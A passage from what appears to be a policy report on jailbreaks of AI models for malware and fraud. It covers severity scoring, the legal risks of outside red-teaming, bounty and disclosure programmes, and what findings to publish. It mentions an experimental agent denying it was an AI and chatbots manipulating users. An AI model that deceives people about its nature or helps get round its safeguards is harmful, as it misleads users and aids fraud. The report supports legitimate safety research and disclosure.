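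The newsletter Resilient Cyber proposes giving the scale to an independent standards group, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 and covers jailbreaks as well as problems such as tampering with training data. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The other founders include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so it would be broader than an industry body but would still include interested parties. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can develop or deploy the most advanced models, which excludes most of the researchers who find jailbreaks.

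It would help to know whether different people give the same jailbreak the same level. Anthropic has asked for criticism of its draft but has not published a test of this. Such a test would take little effort. Five teams from developers, government and universities could grade the same twenty jailbreak reports and compare their levels. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last, so even a consistent disagreement of one level would be large. The results would also show which axis causes most of the disagreements, and capability gain seems the most likely.

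### Why the scales say little about fraud

Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. It would not work well for fraud, because it measures severity mainly by what an attacker becomes able to do, and most fraudsters can already write a message that asks for money. A jailbreak that produces a thousand such messages might therefore score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop there.

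AI helps fraudsters mostly by increasing the number of people they can reach. Suppose a romance scammer can keep up ten conversations a day by hand and 200 with a jailbroken model. Even if the model is only as persuasive as the scammer, it lets the scammer reach 20 times as many people. In the experiment at the German university, the AI's personal emails were less effective than a researcher's but far cheaper. A scale that compared only the best email from each side would show no gain from the AI.

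The other scales are only slightly better. CNAS's universality axis extends beyond cyber, but its unlocks axis gives low scores to capabilities people can already get elsewhere. 0DIN could add a fraud subject to its tests, but it would then have to define fidelity for a message whose success depends on the reader.

A severity scale for fraud would need to measure the economics of the crime more directly, including the cost of each conversation, how many conversations one person can run at once, in how many languages, and how long the accounts last before the developer closes them. It would also need a realistic baseline. Criminals can already download models without safeguards, so the uplift from jailbreaking a commercial model is only the additional help it gives them beyond what those models provide. Testers could estimate this by running the same simulated scam with each model, using the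 same operator and budget, and comparing how many victims each one reaches and how many agree to pay.

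## Legal permission to test

An outside researcher who jailbreaks ChatGPT or Claude usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and may lose their account even before publishing anything. Whether the researcher also breaks the law is much less clear. Some developers and bounty platforms promise not to sue honest testers, but few of these promises clearly cover requests for malicious code or fraud.

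### What the terms forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Developer | What customers may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing"; "circumventing our safeguards" | Case by case, for specific partners, sometimes with written terms |
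| Anthropic | Intentionally bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | With Anthropic's prior authorization |
| Google | Circumvent safety filters, for example by manipulating the model | Google "may make exceptions" on scientific, educational and some other grounds |

OpenAI's rule is the broadest, because it could cover tests that use no jailbreak, even those that send only harmless requests to measure over-refusal. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" elsewhere in the same policy, but doesn't explain how it distinguishes this from safety testing. Its services agreement for business customers also forbids bypassing safety mitigations.

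Anthropic's exemption for security research covers work on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test. Anthropic owns Claude, so a researcher who wants to test Claude's safeguards still needs Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved users adjusted safeguards for security work. This helps someone who uses Claude to test a company's network, but not someone who wants to test the safeguards that ordinary customers face. The rules against generating scams and phishing contain no research exemption.

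The terms also affect experiments on people. Anthropic forbids using fake personas to convince people they are talking to a human. The week-long WhatsApp experiment, in which an agent running mainly on Claude denied being an AI, would appear to need special permission under the current policy.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It concludes that the terms would prohibit independent research on breaching guardrails, whether or not the researchers call it red-teaming. This slightly overstates Google's restrictions, because its policy allows for scientific exceptions, although it gives no procedure for requesting one. A study of several models can also involve several legal systems, since xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's send them to Hangzhou, China.

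### Account bans

Developers can enforce these rules without going to court. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, including attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. It states that a blocked request is not by itself evidence of a violation, so a tester should not lose an account over a single refusal, but could over hundreds of revised requests. Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning through another account.

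Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how common the suspensions were or what prompted them. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, according to the paper.

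However, enforcement is uneven. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and researchers have published many studies that sent openly criminal requests to its models. Company statistics don't help much here. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this total covers bans for every reason.

Fear of being banned may affect research more than the bans themselves. Longpre et al. found from informal discussions with colleagues that uncertainty led some researchers to delay work or choose less sensitive tests. Testers favor models that anyone can download partly because they can run them without an account, so strict terms probably push research away from the systems most customers use.

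### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access, and it allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. A tester normally has a valid account, so a developer would have to argue that the jailbreak exceeded the tester's authorized access.

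In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people "exceed authorized access" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A CFAA claim based only on a breach of the terms of use is therefore fairly weak.

A jailbreak is a harder case because the developer could argue that a classifier is a barrier and that the tester broke through it. The tester could reply that the safeguard limits what the model writes, not which parts of the computer a customer can reach. The tester's argument seems better when the only result is text, but no court appears to have decided the question. Longpre and colleagues consider a lawsuit possible and call the legal analysis complex. As evidence of the risk, they cite action against conventional security researchers.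 They also cite OpenAI's argument in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument while defending itself against the newspaper's lawsuit, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue an academic.

A policy that the Department of Justice adopted in May 2022 makes criminal charges less likely. It directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, defined as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must also try to avoid harming anyone. A tester who sends an AI-written scam to a stranger would struggle to claim this protection.

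The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress. Its coverage of AI is also uncertain. A chatbot that writes a persuasive romance scam may not have a "security flaw", although writing working malware is arguably a security failure. In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), the bounty platform HackerOne asked the department to address this. That October, HackerOne (2024) welcomed the department's support for extending protections to AI research. But its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, still thought in January 2026 that the charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

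Jones's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* reports two further objections from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group believes the word "solely" excludes much real research, presumably because researchers often have other motives, such as payment or publication. It also points out that someone who ignores a cease-and-desist letter may still face charges, so a tester who receives one from a developer would be wise to stop and get legal advice.

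### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. A jailbreak doesn't obviously do this, since refusal training controls what a model writes rather than access to an existing work. But companies can sue under the section, and a wilful breach for commercial gain can be a crime, so researchers asked for an exemption.

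The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201, the anti-hacking provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), every three years. One proposed exemption would have covered "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, including research on harmful output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024). The Library of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's recommendation. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the office's Suzy Wilson said this was not a judgment on the research, and that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

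The refusal was less harmful to testers than it might seem, because they need no exemption if their work falls outside Section 1201. However, the Copyright Office's view would not bind a court in a later lawsuit, so testers still have no binding ruling that they can do without an exemption. Even a full exemption would have left the terms of use in place, and developers could still have closed testers' accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

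### Britain and the European Union

The legal position in Europe is less certain. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, which raises much the same question about jailbreaks as the American law. Britain and the EU also have laws on researchers' access to data from online platforms, but Davidson and colleagues consider it unclear whether these apply to language models. Even if they do, a right to obtain data does not necessarily include permission to bypass a safeguard.

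### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two versions for AI developers. Under the legal version, the developer would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of use. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

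Under the technical version, which covers accounts, developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, let researchers appeal suspensions, and reinstate those they had wrongly suspended. They would also agree not to restrict research merely because it might hurt the company. For most testers of malicious code and fraud, account protection may be the more valuable promise, because losing an account is a more immediate risk than a lawsuit.

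The proposal depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic kept that decision entirely to themselves, so a company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

Longpre and 33 co-authors returned to the problem in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which contains legal wording for developers to adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, gives the central commitment as refraining from legal action if there is no evidence that a researcher broke the developer's rules for testing. This is a useful change because the company would have to point to a broken rule, and the researcher would not have to prove good intentions.

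#### What testers can rely on now

In January 2026, HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that companies can adopt for their own systems. It covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broader than the Justice Department's definition, and it omits the word "solely". The table compares this promise with the 2024 proposal and with the policy dated May 7, 2026, for Anthropic's public bug bounty programme.

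| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's statement | Anthropic's bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over good-faith research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terms of use waived | Yes, for the research | Yes, on a limited basis | No such promise |
| Accounts protected | Reasonable efforts, appeals and reinstatement | No separate promise | No such promise |
| Who decides what is good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic alone |
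| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered | Out of scope |

HackerOne's wording is a clear improvement for testers, but only where a company has adopted it. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, new programmes get the older promise for conventional security research by default, but companies have to choose the AI version. The guidance also rules out withdrawing protection retroactively. The fields for both promises are blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's policy, which suggests Anthropic had adopted neither for that programme.

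Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to report them by email, but its usage policy forbids looking for them without prior authorization. Reporting a jailbreak found by accident is probably safe, but someone who searched for one deliberately has less reason to feel confident and should have written to Anthropic first.

OpenAI's position is also unclear. In its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI refused to pay for "getting the model to write malicious code" but promised safe harbour for research on such problems if testers followed its rules. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in one such campaign, on biology. These campaigns admit selected applicants, and some require a confidentiality agreement. None of this clearly invites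 the public to test for malware or fraud, and the 2024 promise is hard to reconcile with the current ban on unsolicited safety testing.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Developers' 2026 terms have not clearly changed that. A tester's best protection is still written permission from the developer, specifying the accounts, kinds of request and dates covered.

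### Attackers who pose as researchers

Developers have good reason to be careful about making broad promises to researchers, because criminals could claim to be researchers too. If a developer had to leave research accounts open, an attacker might use one to practise jailbreaks for months, and staff would have to investigate every claim to be doing research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. An attacker who used the malware or hid the flaw would get no protection. The promise would also cover only lawsuits by the developer, so the police could still act. This is a convincing answer for the legal safe harbour, because criminals already ignore the terms of use and would gain very little from a promise not to sue honest researchers.

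The argument is less convincing for account access, because a later review can't take back malware an attacker already has. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

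Advance approval could also exclude some researchers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might pick only a few partners or leave out their critics, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard research addendum to the terms of use, which would require ethical oversight. That requirement could exclude researchers at institutions without an ethics board, such as the German university in the phishing experiment, unless developers also accepted other kinds of review.

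Developers could reduce the remaining risk by protecting research accounts from bans while keeping all safeguards on. Testers who want to know how well the safeguards work need them on. An attacker with a research account would then face the same refusals and classifiers as any other customer, and the developer would know which institution had approved the account.

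## Reporting findings to developers

A tester who finds a jailbreak has to give the developer enough detail to fix it without giving criminals a working method. Security researchers and software companies have handled the same problem for decades through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first, allows an agreed time for a fix, and then publishes. This arrangement fits language models less well than ordinary software. Whether a developer has a suitable channel for receiving reports also depends heavily on the type of harm.

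### How disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a short message will open any internet-connected door lock of a certain brand. She reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer, and they agree on an embargo, a period when both keep the flaw secret. The manufacturer writes a patch and sends it to customers' locks. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes her findings. The secrecy keeps burglars from learning about the flaw, and the publication date gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry.

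When several manufacturers use the same faulty component, someone has to coordinate their response. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It accepts reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and helps publish an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar system for AI, and point out that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under CERT/CC's system. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could still tell other affected companies privately.

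*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches. US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to handle

A software patch normally removes a flaw from the updated program, but a jailbreak may still work occasionally or in a slightly different form after the developer retrains the model or a classifier. The tester and the developer therefore need to agree on what counts as a fix before they can decide when an embargo should end. If the developer changes the safeguards without announcing it, outsiders may also be unable to reproduce the finding, and a tester who hasn't saved the conversation would then have little evidence that the jailbreak ever worked.

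Chance causes a second problem, because a model may help on one attempt and refuse on the next. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time and the developer's staff try it five times, there is a 17% chance that they will see only refusals and close the report. A tester can reduce this risk by stating the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Developers also need repeated attempts to check a fix. If a jailbreak used to work 10% of the time, it would have to fail 29 times in a row before the chance of seeing that result with an ineffective fix fell below 5%.

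Some programmes set a minimum success rate. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it would be a poor rule for malicious code. A jailbreak that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

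One technique may work on models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the tester usually has to contact each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The companies also need to agree on an end date for the embargo. If one company fixes its model in a week and lets the tester publish, attackers can use the technique on the other companies' models.

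Testers may not know whose model is at fault. Many companies build products on another developer's model, and the maker of a shopping assistant built this way can't retrain the model inside it. A tester who finds a jailbreak in such a product should probably report it to both companies if the product's maker discloses which model it uses.

### What to put in a report

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, implements the standard form for AI flaws that Longpre and co-authors proposed in 2025. The table groups the tool's main fields and adds what each would mean for a finding about malicious code or fraud.

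| Part of the report | What to include | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version and mode, and whether the tester used the website, the programming interface or another company's product | The same model can have different safeguards in different products |
| Time and place | Date, time, country and session identifiers | Staff can find the conversation in their logs, and some legal duties depend on the country |
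| Behaviour | What the model did, what it should have done, and which policy this broke | A dual-use request may look like a harmless one |
| Reproduction | The steps, with the number of attempts and successes | Staff know how often to retry before they conclude that it doesn't work |
| Evidence | Saved outputs, each with a short description, and whether anyone ran the code | A reply that looks dangerous may be useless |
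| Impact | Who could come to harm and how badly, and whether anyone already has | Staff can decide which reports to handle first |
| Disclosure | Who else knows, and when the tester plans to publish | Public knowledge of a jailbreak makes a fix more urgent |

Most existing reporting forms leave out some of this information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that most had a field only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box. Companies and coordinators that receive reports consider the disclosure status critical, but only CERT/CC and Google had a field for it. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security programme to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems.

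The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Those who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, some of which appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. This seems a sensible compromise, though the optional reproduction steps are nearly essential in a jailbreak report.

Developers add their own requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers ordinary software flaws, but several of its requests suit jailbreaks too. Anthropic asks for one flaw per report, a suggested fix if the researcher has one, and any plans to publish. It also tells researchers not to exploit a flaw further than is necessary to prove that it exists, so a tester who has obtained one piece of working ransomware has no need to collect more.

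### What 264 companies accept

Many companies have no public channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from the lists of the market research firm Gartner. They found that 36% had no such channel and 8% gave only a contact address. About 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying, and 40% ran a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports.

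Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among those that provide models, 48% did, and only 8% had no reporting channel. The overall figures therefore make the situation look somewhat worse than it is for testers of well-known chatbots.

Companies that mentioned AI flaws were much more willing to accept some kinds than others. The table shows how often policies included or excluded six kinds.

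| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The findings at the top of the table mostly harm the company or its customers, whereas a jailbreak that produces malware mostly harms strangers. This may partly explain why companies are less eager to hear about such jailbreaks.

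Piao and colleagues class 39% of the companies as "restrictive", but the label is a little misleading, because 96 of those 103 companies had no channel and only seven expressly refused AI reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI flaws doesn't always mean the company refuses reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The policy data stop in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks.

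### Programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic treats jailbreaks for hacking and for biological weapons in almost opposite ways. It opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after the model returned to service in July 2026. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, also on HackerOne, covers universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI's biology programme resembles Anthropic's biology programme. The table shows the main terms. OpenAI's test and confidentiality terms come from its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

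| | Anthropic, cyber | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| What qualifies | Potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | A universal jailbreak that answers a private set of questions | One prompt that answers five questions |
| Payment | None | Up to $35,000 | Up to $50,000, raised from $25,000 |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes | Yes |
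| Publication | Once the tester and Anthropic have coordinated the timing | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | The agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |

A confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, is a contract in which the tester promises to keep certain information secret. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but very little else. But Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

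The programme also gives participants free access to the latest model and classifiers, with permission to attack them, which most testers lack. Participants in the cyber programme give up payment but can discuss the results sooner. They may also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the two biology agreements allow this.

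Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's programmes to outside pressure, because the open one followed the government's action against Fable 5. The timing supports this, but the programmes also cover different subjects. A software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but a recipe for a biological weapon stays dangerous once it is public. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it is a weaker reason to stop a participant from saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic has fixed it.

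The closed programme has been described as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own terms mention only biological threats. A tester with a chemical weapons jailbreak therefore shouldn't assume it qualifies.

OpenAI runs two broader programmes, one for safety and one for security, but neither is meant for jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, the safety programme covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. The security programme covers flaws in OpenAI's software. OpenAI's staff may move reports between the two, according to SecurityWeek, so a tester who picks the wrong one may not have to start again. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the security programme's maximum reward to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three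 times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

Google pays for reports of security flaws in its AI products. The programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google distinguishes, while reports about harmful content go through separate channels. For jailbreaks, Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and could mark a response as unsafe, but could not describe the technique that produced it. They received no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but says that filling it in does not guarantee any action.

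### Where to send a fraud finding

None of the programmes above clearly covers a jailbreak that makes a model write romance scams. Anthropic's cyber programme would probably accept a jailbreak for phishing messages that deliver malware, but not one for fraud without malware, which its cyber classifiers don't cover.

Email seems to be the most suitable way to report other fraud findings to Anthropic. Its 2025 policy directs reports of jailbreaks and safety issues to its user safety team. A newer policy for its security bounty, dated May 2026, gives a different address for the same kinds of problem, so a careful tester could write to both. Both policies exclude "social engineering (including phishing attempts)". The phrase almost certainly refers to tricking Anthropic's own staff rather than to fraudulent content from the model, because each policy separately invites reports about what the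 model produces.

OpenAI has a public form for reporting content that breaks its policies, which should cover scam messages. Longpre and colleagues found no process for sharing these reports with other organisations or publishing them. At Google, a tester can use only the feedback buttons and the legal form. SpaceXAI directs all reports of problems with model behaviour to a safety email address.

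These routes work better for reporting a single bad answer than a pattern across many conversations, and much fraud takes the second form. A tester should include the session identifiers for the whole exchange and explain what the messages would achieve together, because staff who saw only one friendly message might reasonably think nothing was wrong.

### Objections and developers' replies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly that many developers have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing agreements can silence researchers indefinitely, and that developers grade the findings themselves by private standards. Both work in AI safety research and could benefit from better terms, and some of their evidence comes from their own experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon,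 and received only an automated reply.

#### Missing channels

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policy, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that the company can fix directly.

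The point about the user's own session is much less convincing for malicious code, because the user can copy the program out and run it against someone else. It does make sense when a customer tricks a chatbot into being rude.

The argument about fixes is partly right. No developer can promise to remove every jailbreak, and a programme that paid for every rude answer would quickly fill up with trivial reports. But developers can act against particular techniques, as Anthropic did with the one Amazon reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. OpenAI also pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, so it evidently finds some of these reports useful. Developers could reasonably accept reports of universal or severe jailbreaks in every field and leave minor ones to the feedback button.

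Anyone can use a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. The form addresses only part of that complaint, because the page mentions no payment, reply or right to publish.

They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record of a known risk could later help prove negligence. They mention that OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about why any particular report went unanswered. It would be just as plausible that the developer had too many messages to answer.

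#### Confidentiality agreements

Developers have good reason to want findings kept secret until the problem is fixed, and some reason to want secrecy afterwards. Publishing a fixed jailbreak may show attackers where to look for the next one, and participants who published the test questions would spoil them for later rounds.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of this. They would let agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. These exceptions look well chosen, because neither kind of disclosure has to include a usable method. Without them, a tester who has an agreement with one company could be unable to warn others whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

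Strict terms may also deter people from taking part, and some jailbreakers already publish their findings on the social network X. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may be tempted to sell jailbreaks on a black market. Its open cyber programme provides a legitimate channel but does not pay researchers.

#### Private grading

In its biology programme, Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide payments, at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to underrate findings, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They want each developer to publish a rubric that an expert in the field could apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. If the developer overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

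An attacker could learn from a very detailed rubric for biological weapons which pieces of information matter most, so developers may have to keep part of it private. This is less of a concern for cyber jailbreaks, since Anthropic has already published its draft severity scale. An appeal to an independent expert would help in both fields, because the expert could see the private parts without making them public.

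### How long the developer gets

An embargo without an end date gives the developer little reason to hurry. Under its security bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for allowing publication. Anthropic is stricter when it reports flaws in other organisations' software. It says it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch.

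Outside testers can set their own deadlines for publishing findings unless they have signed an agreement that prevents it. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets its deadline in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. It generally tells the developer about a new security vulnerability first and then waits no more than 60 days to publish. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem, and it may warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

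The 60-day rule covers only what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if it is widely agreed to be undesirable, is reproducible, has a feasible technical fix, and gives malicious actors meaningful help that could soon lead to harm. Most of these are conventional software flaws, but Transluce also includes the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and some of those related to hacking or biology. Including jailbreaks is somewhat inconsistent with requiring a feasible fix, since developers often say jailbreaks don't have one.

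Transluce calls most other problems with a model's conduct behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to notify the developer before publishing. It considers whether the developer could fix the flaw and is likely to do so in the time allowed, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot tends to manipulate lonely users, for example, publishing early may help people choose a safer product while giving criminals very little they can use.

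A narrow jailbreak that produces scam messages would probably fall into this second group. There is still a good case for giving the developer notice, because publishing the technique would help fraudsters. Publishing only the fact that a model readily writes scams would do less damage and might be useful to banks and the public.

Transluce may, however, give no notice to developers who lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or who have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. It may also withhold some of its test prompts, even from the developer, to check later that a fix works on more than the examples it supplied. A confidentiality agreement that Transluce has signed in return for special access can override the 60 days.

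Transluce designed its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Transluce says the requirement is that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in those evaluations. As described, the requirement sets no notice period, so one evaluator could comply with a limit of 30 days and another with 180. But developers can learn an evaluator's rules before testing starts, which should prevent some disputes later.

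### Sending one report to several developers

FLARE-AI is also meant to make it easier to report one jailbreak to many companies. The tester fills in a single form, and the tool suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive it. It can convert the report into the formats different organisations use, including CERT/CC's. Its designers intend flaws that affect many systems to trigger CERT/CC's process for coordinating several companies. The tool does not store reports by default, and testers can also download a report and send it themselves.

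Barton-Cooper and Gleave say FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but at its launch in July 2026 Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A tester reporting an unfixed jailbreak should check the list of recipients carefully, because the tool preselects some, and these can include public incident databases as well as developers. Its designers plan to give databases only public information and developers the full technical details, but a mistake could still end an embargo early. Longpre and colleagues also warn that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers, which is one reason not to store them.

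Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who submitters are, grade their findings by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models.

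Such a body would need developers to pay for it and accept its grades, and they have little reason to volunteer for unfavourable statistics. But some of the necessary cooperation already exists, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information about jailbreaks and defences. How much they share is not public, and a tester can't rely on them to pass a report along. For now, a tester who wants several developers to know about a jailbreak still has to contact each of them.

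## Deciding what to publish

After reporting a jailbreak to the developer, a tester has to decide what to make public. A finding has several parts, from the fact that a weakness exists to the exact prompts and the code used in the test. The tester can publish some of these, delay others and keep the rest private.

### What readers and attackers gain

| Part of the finding | What readers gain | What attackers gain |
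|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | Users can be careful, and the developer comes under pressure to fix it | A reason to start looking |
| Success rates | Customers and governments can compare models | A guide to which model to use |
| The general class of technique | Other developers can test their own models and block similar attacks | A starting point for a search |
| Exact prompts | Other researchers can repeat the test and check the fix | A working method, until somebody blocks it |
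| Model outputs | Other researchers can check the judge's verdicts | Possibly a finished program or message |
| Test requests | Other teams can run the same test on new models | Usually little, though the requests could help train a model to comply |
| Code for running the test | Other teams can repeat it cheaply | A way to automate a search |

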